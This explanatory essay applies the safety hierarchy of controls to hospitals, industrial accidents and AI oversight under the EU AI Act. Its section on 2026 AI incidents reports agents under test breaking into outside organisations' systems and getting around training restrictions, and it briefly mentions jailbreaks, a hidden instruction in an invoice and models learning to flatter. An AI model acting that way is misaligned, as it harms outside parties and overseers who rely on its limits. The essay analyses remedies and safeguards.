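American product liability law has juries apply a ranking similar to the designers' "design, guard and warn" after somebody has been hurt. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. If a safer design is reasonable, the manufacturer must adopt it rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

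Under the older *Restatement (Second)*, by contrast, a seller who gave a warning could assume that users would read and heed it, and a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. The Texas Supreme Court considered both approaches in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label forbidding it, and the tyre exploded. He argued that a different design for the wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. The court upheld the verdict in his favour. It held that the label was not a complete defence, but that a jury could consider it when deciding whether the product was reasonably safe.

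Courts in each state decide how far to follow Restatements, which are not statutes. The principle is also limited in the same way as a duty to do what is "feasible", because the injured person generally has to show that a better design was reasonable. If no such design was available, the manufacturer may rely on an adequate warning.

### What a firm that relies on vigilance must show

None of these texts forbids a firm from relying on people's attention. Suppose the company with the storage tank relies on an operator to answer the high-level alarm instead of buying an automatic trip. In the EU, it must first try to avoid the risk or combat it at source, then fit the monitoring job to the operator and train them for it. If the operator misses the alarm, the company is still responsible. At a Californian refinery, it would also need a written account of the inherent, passive and active measures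 it considered and why each rejected measure was infeasible.

An American employer dealing with solvent vapour or noise has an easier task, because administrative controls are a permitted first choice and the employer need not prove that a device was infeasible. These controls must still bring exposure below the legal limit, which an inspector can check with an instrument. A machine seller has the least freedom, because it may leave to the user's care only the risks that remain after safe design and guarding. Unlike these texts, the EU AI Act makes human oversight itself a duty for high-risk systems.

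A company still needs a good reason to leave out a safeguard after the rule requiring it is repealed. The law firm Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* advises plants to consider whether dropping safeguards that EPA no longer requires could expose them to negligence claims after an accident. In such a case, the tank company has a defence if its records show that it worked out the cost of the trip, tested its operators with drills and found their response reliable. If the records show only that it sent the operators on a course, the injured person's lawyer will ask why nobody considered the trip.

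## What organisations change after an accident

Most of these duties apply before an accident. Afterwards, an organisation chooses remedies with one particular failure in mind, often a person's. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, an investigator who follows the hierarchy of controls first looks for a change that would have made the mistake impossible or harmless, even though retraining the nurse is the obvious remedy. Many hospitals tell their investigators to do this, and researchers have counted how often they do.

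### How hospital investigators grade a remedy

Hospitals commonly investigate serious incidents by root cause analysis, in which a small team works out what happened and why, then recommends changes. In 2001 the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, modelled a scale for grading these changes on the NIOSH hierarchy. The scale, called the action hierarchy, has three grades, and changes with a stronger grade rely less on people remembering to do a task correctly.

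The scale reached other hospitals through the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). The Foundation added the "2", for a second A meaning "action", because it considers an analysis that changes nothing a waste of time.

Suppose a nurse connects a patient's intravenous line to the air pump of an inflatable leg sleeve, which could force air into a vein. The team could propose a remedy at each grade.

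| Grade | Possible remedy | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Buy tubing whose fittings cannot physically join the two devices | Keep old tubing and universal adaptors off the ward |
| Intermediate | Add a step to a checklist: trace each tube to its source before connecting it | Use the checklist and look at the tube |
| Weaker | Put a caution label on the air pump, or train staff to tell the tubes apart | Notice the label, or remember the training |

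The grades do not follow the NIOSH levels closely. Elimination has no grade of its own, so replacing a revolving door that patients fall in, which removes a hazard, gets the same grade as introducing bar codes for medicines, which adds a check. The stronger grade also includes "tangible involvement by leadership", such as executives talking to ward staff and making sure workloads are balanced. These actions may do a great deal of good, but they are not engineered safeguards.

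The Foundation grades a second check as a weaker remedy if one nurse calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation, and as an intermediate one if both calculate the dose independently. It gives no reason, but process engineers would recognise the distinction, because a reviewer who has seen the first answer is more likely to accept a mistake in it.

The Foundation does not accept human error as a root cause. If a trained, well-intentioned person made a mistake in ordinary working conditions, it argues, someone else can make it too. Retraining that person does not prevent others from making the mistake, and retraining everyone soon loses its effect as staff turn over. Teams should therefore look for whatever made the error easy.

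Each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate remedy. Teams may recommend weaker ones as temporary measures, and the Foundation accepts that training and new policies are often necessary, though seldom enough on their own. The chief executive or another senior manager should approve or reject each remedy and explain any rejection to the team in writing. One named person should then carry out each approved remedy, because assigning it to a committee dilutes responsibility.

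A team can meet this standard with a checklist. California's refinery rule is much stricter, requiring an employer to justify in writing every safer measure it rejects. The preference for engineered safeguards has still spread widely. The Joint Commission accredits many American hospitals, and its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* repeats the Foundation's warning about relying on training alone. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, includes a version of the scale in its *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, and the CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool* is a one-page copy for Canadian doctors.

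### What investigators choose

Investigators mostly choose the remedies that the scale ranks last. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) made the first systematic count in *Successful risk assessment may not always lead to successful risk control*, a review of published studies of root cause analysis in healthcare. They used a simpler scale of three levels: elimination, design controls (roughly NIOSH's engineering level) and administrative controls. Liberati and colleagues report that 78% of the remedies in the review were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated a hazard.

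Kwok, Mah and Pang's *Our first review* (2020) covers all 214 root cause analyses that Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes produced over two years. Nearly two-thirds concerned medication errors that could have caused death or permanent harm. Two reviewers independently graded each remedy on an adapted version of the VA scale, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 760 remedies, 18 were strong, 116 medium and 626 weak. Training, education and counselling accounted for 466 of them. Only two were engineering controls, such as interlocks, that force the correct action.

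The weak remedies included 104 recommendations for further study, some of which may have led to something stronger. Leaving them out lowers the weak share only from 82% to about 80%. The medium remedies included policy reviews, audits, closer supervision and checklists, all of which work only if people carry them out. Counting these as weak would raise the weak share to about 93%.

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, found a better mix in a sample of 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. About half of the remedies were medium and 43% weak, which leaves about 6% strong. But their medium grade also covers changes to policies and guidelines. One of their examples of a strong remedy is an electronic form that lets staff change the criteria for an emergency call only if a doctor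 of registrar rank or above authorises the change. Like the prescribing software that waits for a pharmacist, the form ensures that somebody senior responds but cannot ensure that the response is right.

| Study | Remedies | Highest grade | Middle grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, published studies | Not stated here | 3.3% | The rest | 78% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
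| Bowditch and colleagues, Australia | About 1,300 | About 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Challinor and colleagues, England, root cause analysis | 57 | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Challinor and colleagues, England, newer method | 136 | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The first and last two rows use the simpler scale, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the others.

A comparison at one large English mental health trust suggests that better investigations do not necessarily lead to better remedies. The National Health Service has been replacing root cause analysis, which traces a chain of causes back from the accident, with an approach that examines how the parts of a workplace interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven investigations of each kind at the trust. The newer investigations involved patients and families more, and their reports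 scored higher for quality, averaging 1.73 out of 2 against 1.09. The newer reports also contained more than twice as many remedies, but 89% of these were administrative, compared with 82% under the old method.

The study does not show that the new method made remedies weaker. With samples this small, a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance, and the newer investigations covered only homicides and non-accidental deaths, while the older ones also covered a medication error and a physical illness. But the new method clearly did not produce the shift towards design controls that its supporters might have hoped for. In both groups, the most common remedy was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

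Some controls in mental health care are also hard to classify. Challinor and colleagues count a red, amber and green scale for escalating concerns as a design control, although staff must choose the colour and act on it. They suggest that an alarm on top of a door could "eliminate" a place where a patient might hang themselves, but staff would still have to respond to the alarm and reach the patient in time.

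*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 remedies from hospital studies in six countries and found that fewer than 7% were strong. The review includes the Hong Kong study, so it does not independently confirm that study's figures. None of the eleven studies reviewed described a specific method for coming up with remedies, although investigators had techniques for finding causes.

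These counts measure how far investigators follow the ranking, not how many patients their remedies protected. Kwok and colleagues did not check whether hospitals carried out the remedies or whether the errors stopped. Someone who doubts the ranking, as Liberati and colleagues do for hospitals, could conclude from the same figures that the scale undervalues sensible changes to clinical work.

The best evidence against that reading is a comparison by James Bagian, who helped to lead the Foundation's work on RCA2. Card, Simsekler and colleagues describe in *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique* how he used Joint Commission data to compare announced with unannounced inspections. Hospitals complied with engineering changes about equally well in both, but they complied with administrative controls much less when inspectors arrived without warning. This supports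 the premise that devices keep working when people pay less attention. However, the comparison covers only compliance, and hospitals may comply fully with a control that doesn't prevent accidents.

### Why practice falls short of the doctrine

Cost is the most obvious reason. New tubing for a whole hospital needs a budget, while a reminder at a staff meeting costs almost nothing. The Foundation accepts that money matters, but it wants investigators to recommend the most effective remedies they can think of, including expensive ones, and leave senior managers to decide whether the benefit is worth the expense.

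Authority may matter as much. All the hospitals in the Hong Kong study use the same electronic record system. If a team finds a flaw in it, the correction must pass through consultations, hospital committees, organisation-wide committees and feasibility tests, which usually takes months if not years. Colleagues may also ask why one person's mistake should require a change for 43 hospitals. Kwok and colleagues suspect that teams propose training partly to avoid responsibility for this process.

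In one recurring error, several patients received drugs to which they had known allergies because staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box that the software could not check against prescriptions. Some investigation teams recommended recording allergies in a form the software could read, while others recommended training or stricter checks of patients' allergy histories. Each team saw only one incident, so none could tell that the same box was causing repeated errors. Kwok and colleagues recommend analysing similar incidents together, which would also strengthen the case for paying for a software change.

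Deadlines also encourage weaker remedies. Peerally (2016) gave the time allowed for an investigation as 60 days in the UK and 45 in the United States, and Hong Kong's teams have eight weeks. In that time a team can schedule a training session but can only propose a redesign. The textbook *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety* describes a similar problem in other industries, where firms often put off correcting a design error until the next shutdown, software update or change of premises. In the meantime they add a procedure for the workers, and if it fails, they can easily blame the workers for not following it. The Foundation allows weak remedies as temporary measures, but somebody has to replace them later, after the investigators have returned to their ordinary jobs.

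Many investigations also stop too early to identify a stronger remedy. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) finds that analyses commonly end at a human error without examining what lay behind it. In Hong Kong, 46% of the root causes concerned staff behaviour, and the largest single group, 30%, was failure to follow a policy or guideline. Many reports called this a "violation" when somebody had just forgotten a step. A team that thinks a nurse broke a rule will naturally recommend reminding the nurse of it.

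This is partly a matter of skill. The Hong Kong hospitals had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009. Card and colleagues point out that engineers created risk assessment techniques for other engineers, who are trained to design solutions, whereas doctors and nurses are not. To test whether prompts would help, they ran an online experiment with healthcare workers and risk managers, split into two groups. Both groups first brainstormed remedies for a fatal overdose. They then considered a patient's suicide, and this time one group received prompts based on the hierarchy, such as "elimination" and "design controls", with definitions and examples.

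The share of non-administrative remedies rose from 10% to 29% among the 24 people who received the prompts and fell from 18% to 12% among the other 41. The prompted group also proposed about twice as many administrative remedies as before.

However, the experiment compared the methods on a single scenario, and it assessed proposed remedies, some of which nobody would adopt. One participant proposed closing the hospital's psychiatric services to prevent the suicide, which would eliminate the hazard from the hospital but leave the patients ill. Card and colleagues also counted moving the mixing of drugs to the pharmacy as elimination, although a pharmacist can also add a drug twice. They caution that the remedies hospitals carry out are most often administrative and least often elimination. In the survey behind *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, most health staff disagreed that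 hospitals reliably carry out investigators' recommendations.

### Buncefield: a better device after a device failed

Large accidents can overcome these obstacles because they bring regulatory scrutiny and money. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed while a pipeline was filling it with petrol. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

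The tank already had two devices that should have prevented this. One was a gauge that showed the control room how full the tank was. It had stuck repeatedly in the preceding months, and it stuck again that night. The other was an independent high-level switch, which should have raised an alarm and cut off the flow. The switch worked only if a padlock held its test lever in the right position, but the people who installed and maintained it did not know what the padlock was for and had not fitted it.

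The human errors at Buncefield were mainly in looking after the devices. In 2007 the official investigation board recommended automatic overfill protection for fuel depots of this kind, rather than closer supervision of the gauges. The protection had to meet IEC 61511, be physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge, and stop the flow without waiting for an operator. Regulators and the industry then made the recommendation a common standard for existing and new sites. Their guidance also covered shift handovers, fatigue, staffing and regular testing of the new equipment.

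The hierarchy explains why the board preferred an automatic shut-off to a more watchful operator. The demand for separation came instead from process engineers' concern with common-cause failure. Applying the hierarchy would not have revealed the missing padlock, since a well-maintained switch and a badly maintained one rank at the same level. The change was possible partly because British law already required operators of major hazard sites to take all necessary measures to prevent accidents, so the regulator could enforce a stricter standard without waiting for Parliament. IEC 61511 had also given engineers an agreed way to specify how reliable the shut-off should be.

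Wong and Pawlicki describe a risk in remedies of this kind. When a second barrier stops an accident, staff may not notice that the first has failed, so the first can go on deteriorating. Adding a barrier also makes the system more complicated and may encourage people to take more risks. For a fuel depot, this is a reason to record every time the automatic shut-off operates and to investigate it as a failure of the ordinary controls, but not a reason to do without the shut-off. The shut-off automates a control but does not eliminate the hazard, because the depots still store petrol.

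### Chatsworth: a device that had waited for decades

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, entered single track and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the commuter train's engineer had missed the signal because he was sending text messages, which the railway's rules prohibited. The NTSB also named the lack of positive train control as a contributing cause.

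Positive train control is a form of automatic train control. Onboard equipment compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not slow down in time. The engineer still drives, so the system adds an engineered safeguard to a human one. A second track would have come closer to eliminating the hazard of a head-on collision, because trains travelling in opposite directions would no longer have shared the line.

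Just over a month after the accident, a new law required railways to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous materials. The Federal Railroad Administration had by then banned train crews from using personal phones on duty, an administrative control that took weeks to introduce. Installing the system took much longer because railways struggled with radio spectrum, software and the need for one company's trains to work on another's track, and Congress extended the deadline. In 2015, eight people died when an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, on a stretch where the system was not yet working. The railways finished the required installation at the end of 2020, twelve years after the law.

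This remedy was already part of the doctrine long before the accident. The NTSB had called for automatic protection against train collisions since around 1970 and had listed it among its most wanted safety improvements since 1990, but it could not make anyone pay for it. The regulator estimated that its rule would cost about twenty times the value of the expected safety benefits. An agency that had to justify the rule on those figures would probably not have adopted it. Congress could require it anyway, and was already working on a railway safety bill when 25 deaths in a large city gave the measure political force.

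The episode is therefore weak evidence that organisations follow the hierarchy when they learn from accidents. The preference for a device had been on record for decades but had little effect until a disaster removed the objection to its cost. The hierarchy does not address whether the money could have saved more lives elsewhere, for example on level crossings, because it ranks remedies for one hazard at a time.

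### Airline crews: strengthening the people

Airlines have relied heavily on engineered safeguards, but one of their best-known remedies deals with how crew members communicate. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people, although its fuel gauges were working. The NTSB concluded that the captain had not monitored the fuel properly or responded properly to his crew's remarks about it, and that the other two crew members had not made the danger clear enough.

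The NTSB recommended training in what became known as crew resource management. Captains practise asking for information and listening to it, and junior crew members practise saying plainly that something is wrong. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began its programme in 1981. Other airlines followed, and the Federal Aviation Administration later made the training compulsory for the crews of large carriers. In the better programmes, a full crew flies a complete simulated flight in which a problem develops, then discusses a recording of how it communicated.

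On a strict reading of the hierarchy, this training is an administrative control, and a device would be preferable. Better low-fuel warnings would have been useful, but the crew already had the information they needed. The captain had to weigh the landing gear problem against the remaining fuel, and nobody could readily have built a device to make that decision for him. The action hierarchy ranks the training higher than the NIOSH list does, because it grades simulation with regular refreshers as intermediate and ordinary training as weaker. Airline training is also repeated throughout a career, unlike most hospital training.

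There is stronger evidence that the training improves crews' behaviour than that it prevents accidents. Studies have generally found that crews value it, learn from it and communicate better in simulators. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the following decades, but airlines were also adopting ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and more reliable engines, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the training caused.

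The value of crew training is easiest to see when no device fits the emergency. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, and with them the normal flight controls, a failure its designers had considered too unlikely to plan for. The captain accepted help from a training pilot who happened to be travelling as a passenger, and they steered with the engines' thrust. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived, and the captain gave much of the credit to the crew's training.

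### What companies changed after incidents with AI agents

AI companies began announcing remedies for serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026. These remedies can be sorted in the same way, although the companies did not present them as applications of the hierarchy.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted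 outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an interruption of one of Amazon's cloud services the previous December to Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. Amazon publicly disputed this. It blamed user error, specifically wrongly configured access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It had nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which serve customers.

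| Remedy | Company | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pause release-focused training for two weeks | OpenAI | Elimination while the pause lasts |
| Hold the largest planned training run | OpenAI | Elimination until the run starts |
| Halt outside hacking evaluations and pause riskier training environments | Anthropic | Elimination while the halt lasts |
| Make the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced hacking requests | OpenAI | Engineered |
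| Rewrite internal safety rules | OpenAI | Human |
| Place outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, with a matching pledge from OpenAI | Human |
| Require peer review for access to production systems | Amazon | Human |

Two of these are only loosely connected to the incidents. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, because it had rated the model's hacking ability as critical, so it would probably have added the refusals even without the breach. The refusals also protect outsiders from the model's users, not from an agent that OpenAI runs. The pledges on outside evaluators followed a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on slowing the pace of AI development.

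The pauses were examples of elimination, the strongest type of remedy and the rarest in the hospital figures. A hospital cannot stop treating patients while it redesigns a form, but a company can stop a training run the same day, on its own authority. Elimination was also the fastest remedy here, although the companies lost time against their competitors.

The pause was also temporary. An agent that is not running can do no harm, but the hazard returns when the run resumes. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction during training, and the company announced a wider pause. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The lasting remedy will move the company from elimination to engineering controls if those safeguards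 are devices that keep agents away from outside systems, or to the bottom of the hierarchy if they are mainly more people watching.

On the hospital scale, Amazon's peer review is a double check, because a colleague reads a proposed change before approving it. This is a weaker remedy than having two people work out the change independently. Amazon says the cause was an overly broad permission. Narrowing such permissions would be an engineered remedy, because the tool could not then make the change even if the reviewer approved it without looking.

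## Where human oversight of AI falls in the ranking

NIOSH wrote its levels for solvents, noise and machinery, so anyone applying them to an AI system has to decide what the hazard is. A solvent's hazard is its toxicity, and the nearest equivalent in an AI system that decides or acts is its power to do harm through actions such as sending money, deleting files or refusing someone a loan. Overseeing the system does not reduce that power, just as checking the exhaust fan does not make the solvent less toxic.

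### The levels applied to an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 200 invoices a day, averaging $100 each, and is considering an AI agent that would read and pay them.

| Level | Measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Give the agent no means of sending money | Clerks make their own mistakes |
| Substitution | Use a simple program that pays only when invoice, order and delivery note agree exactly | The order itself is wrong |
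| Engineering | Have the bank cap the agent's spending and pay only suppliers on a list the agent cannot edit | The agent pays a listed supplier twice, within the cap |
| Administrative | Have a clerk approve payments, review them every week, and train the staff | The clerk is busy, absent or mistaken |

Personal protective equipment has no close counterpart. Insurance against wrong payments comes nearest, because it does nothing until the harm has reached the firm.

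The firm can easily claim elimination without achieving it. If the agent draws up the payment list and a clerk sends it to the bank with one click, the agent has no access to the money, but its mistakes still reach the bank unless the clerk catches them, just as with an approval prompt. To eliminate the hazard, the firm would have to stop using the agent for this job or have the clerk work out the payments.

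The bank's limits are engineering controls because they hold whatever the model does. An agent that misreads an invoice, or obeys a fraudster's instruction hidden in one, cannot exceed them. But a cap limits the size of a loss without reducing the number of mistakes. The wholesaler normally pays about $20,000 a day, so it needs a slightly higher daily cap, say $25,000. If a clerk checks the account every evening, the firm can lose at most $25,000 before somebody notices. If the clerk checks only every fifth working day, it can lose up to $125,000. The cap also fails if staff raise it whenever it gets in the way, just as an interlock fails if someone leaves the bypass key in it.

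*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common names for three forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. All three are administrative controls, but they differ in when the person acts and how much labour they require. At two minutes an invoice, a clerk approving all 200 would spend six hours and forty minutes a day, most of the labour the firm hoped to save. A clerk on the loop has less to do, but is in the same position as the tank operator waiting for an alarm.

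Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advise firms to use human approval only for decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. They would have a person approve a reimbursement that a chatbot offers a customer, but not its answer about where to find a form. They expect constant human intervention to add errors when software enhances photographs by fixed criteria. They also warn that a poorly defined human check can give a false sense of security.

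### Instructions to a model and checks by a second model

The wholesaler could also give the agent an instruction, such as never to pay a new supplier without asking. The instruction most resembles an administrative control like the print shop's rule about closing the ink cans, except that the model, not a worker, has to follow it. Because it works only if the model does so, it is not much like a guard or a cap. It is not a human safeguard either, since no person has to act for it to work.

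Training a model to refuse certain requests raises the same difficulty. Refusals are engineered safeguards, but users can sometimes bypass them with prompts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. That figure is not a failure rate without the number of attempts, but it does show that training a model to refuse is a weaker safeguard than never giving it the permission.

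A second AI model that checks each payment before it goes out does not fit neatly into any one level of the hierarchy. It can block a payment automatically, like an interlock, but its decision depends on a judgment about whether the invoice looks genuine, as a supervisor's would. Process engineers would also ask whether the second model is independent of the first, since two copies of one model given the same forged invoice are likely to make the same mistake.

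The wholesaler could make the check more independent by using another developer's model and showing it the order and delivery note but not the first model's reasoning. Some engineers prefer a guard much simpler than the system it guards, because they can understand and test it thoroughly. The program that compares three documents would be such a guard.

### The York ranking

In *AI Guardrails*, McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, propose a five-level ranking specifically for AI. The university's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces their work, raises the question of whether the popular idea of "guardrails" is too simple. Human control comes third in the ranking, and only where there is time for a person to decide. The engineers doubt whether the third and fourth levels are in the right order. On NIOSH's list, human control would normally come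 fourth, with no such condition.

In an earlier article, *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019), McDermid explained that a person can override a system only with enough time, knowledge and skill. The person needs enough time to understand what the system proposes, and their knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a recommended prison sentence can consult case law, but someone who knows only what the system reports may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". Skill fades without practice, as it may for drivers of highly automated cars.

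Where people cannot meet these conditions, McDermid suggests two substitutes. One is an automated off switch, like the systems that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The other, for systems that would be dangerous if they simply stopped, is to keep them working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car might need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship might need several days to reach port. Engineers then have to show that the switch detects trouble reliably and in time, or that the car can still drive safely with a fault, which McDermid considers harder to show.

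McDermid counts all of this as human control, because a person decides beforehand whether to let the system operate. The control becomes less direct as it moves from overriding a decision to trusting an off switch and then to trusting the system to reach safety. This order starts with the person, whereas NIOSH ranks measures that depend on people last. Choosing not to deploy a system is also a human decision, but it counts as elimination on NIOSH's list.

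The wholesaler can give its clerk time to check payments to new suppliers by having the bank hold each one overnight. The hold is an engineered control, but it prevents a loss only if the clerk uses the time. The clerk also needs to phone the supplier on a known number, because the agent's summary may repeat the fraud. After a year of approving correct payments, the clerk may have lost the habit of looking for wrong ones. An overnight hold with an independent phone call is a much better safeguard than a prompt the clerk must answer in ten seconds, yet both are approval by a person, so a fixed rank for human control is hard to defend.

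### The three-step method for the most capable models

The wholesaler can withhold powers from a finished model, but the model's developer can also try to keep dangerous abilities out of it. Ziosi and colleagues apply the three-step method to this problem for "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They take the method from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide for people who write standards. The guide puts the steps in this order because safety built into a product is likely to last, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow the information they are given.

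Ziosi and colleagues sort the available measures by where they act, starting with the data from which a model learns.

| Level | Typical measures | Difficulty they report |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Filters make errors and can lower the quality of the data |
| Model | Train with human feedback, or make the model "unlearn" an ability | Attackers can often bring the ability back |
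| System | Monitor the model, and filter its inputs and outputs | Steering a model is unreliable, and monitoring signals can go out of date |
| Ecosystem | Publish documentation and report incidents | Few reported incidents lead to visible corrective action |

The data level is closest to inherently safe design. If a model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, no filter has to stop it from explaining how. Early evidence suggests that filtering training data can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Ziosi and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can always control risk at the source, or tell in advance which measures will work best. That is a serious problem for the ranking, which starts at the top because the measures there are expected to work better.

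Their levels also put human judgement in more than one place. A person reviewing a model's suspicious behaviour belongs to the system level, because monitoring only detects a problem and somebody or something has to respond. People also rate a model's answers during training, one level higher. Their mistakes and disagreements then become part of the model, and a model trained to win approval may learn to flatter its users. In such cases human error is built into a design measure, as it was in the badly designed pipe at Sellafield.

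Spending caps also fit the ranking badly. A cap acts on the system around the model, so it would rank below data filtering, even though a firm can test whether its bank refuses a payment far more easily than whether a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues describe their ranking as an attempt to align with the three-step method, and it is best used to decide where to look first.

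### Hazard elimination in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. British nuclear operators began producing them in the 1960s, and AI companies have started to adopt them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the order in which safety engineers do the work behind a safety case. Developers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they cannot, they make harm less likely or less severe. Whoever is responsible for the remaining risk then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

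One example is a model that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model gets this ability from its training data, which is too vast for developers to remove every relevant passage, so they cannot fully eliminate the hazard. They can train the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, but this works imperfectly, so they add further safeguards, including training it to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible might then accept a side effect, such as a model that flatters users more.

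Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not just because it passed its tests. Timing matters especially for elimination, because a company that writes its safety case after training can no longer choose different training data without starting again. The only way left to eliminate the hazard completely is not to release the model. Even that may not be enough, since agents used inside the company can cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

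In this sequence, human oversight during use is one possible way to reduce risk and has no fixed rank. At the end, people also decide how much remaining risk to accept. A better device doesn't remove the need for that decision, because somebody has to decide whether the device is good enough.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts design first

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and some that are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, must run a risk management process throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 5, a provider must ensure:

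- (a) that design and development eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible"
- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated"
- (c) information for deployers (the organisations that use the system) and, where appropriate, training.

For a system that scores loan applicants, a design measure could be to leave out data that stands in for ethnicity. A control measure could make the system decline to score people with incomplete records. The provider would then tell the bank which applicants the system scores unreliably, and perhaps train the bank's loan officers.

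The sequence closely follows the three-step method, but its wording is weaker than the Machinery Regulation's "in the order given". The provider must ensure all three steps, and the order comes mainly from the phrase about risks that cannot be eliminated. The first step also includes both elimination and reduction, so a provider that could remove a risk by design but only reduces it is not plainly in breach. An earlier draft would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible. The final text requires this as far as "technically" feasible, and requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

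Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the only way to reduce a risk is for a bank to hire more loan officers, Article 9 probably does not cover it. The three-part list does not mention human oversight, although a provider could offer an override button as a control measure under (b).

### Article 14 makes oversight a separate duty

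The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A loan officer who can see a score but has no authority to depart from it would not meet these requirements.

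Paragraph 2 comes closest to ranking oversight. It requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". This gives oversight a special role in addressing the risks that remain after other measures, which matches its place in the hierarchy. But "in particular" does not limit oversight to those risks, and paragraph 1 requires it for every high-risk system, however little risk remains.

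The EU AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty that applies alongside the duty to design out risks, rather than ranking it last. Under the hierarchy of controls, an employer who installs a good enough interlock on a fan may stop paying someone to check it. Under the Act, a provider whose credit system makes fewer errors than any loan officer must still let a loan officer overrule it. The provider also cannot use the loan officer as an excuse for poor design, because the duty to design out risks in Article 9(5)(a) still applies. Article 9 also covers risks that remain after the other requirements are met, including the oversight requirement in Article 14, so neither article clearly comes after the other. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements interact.

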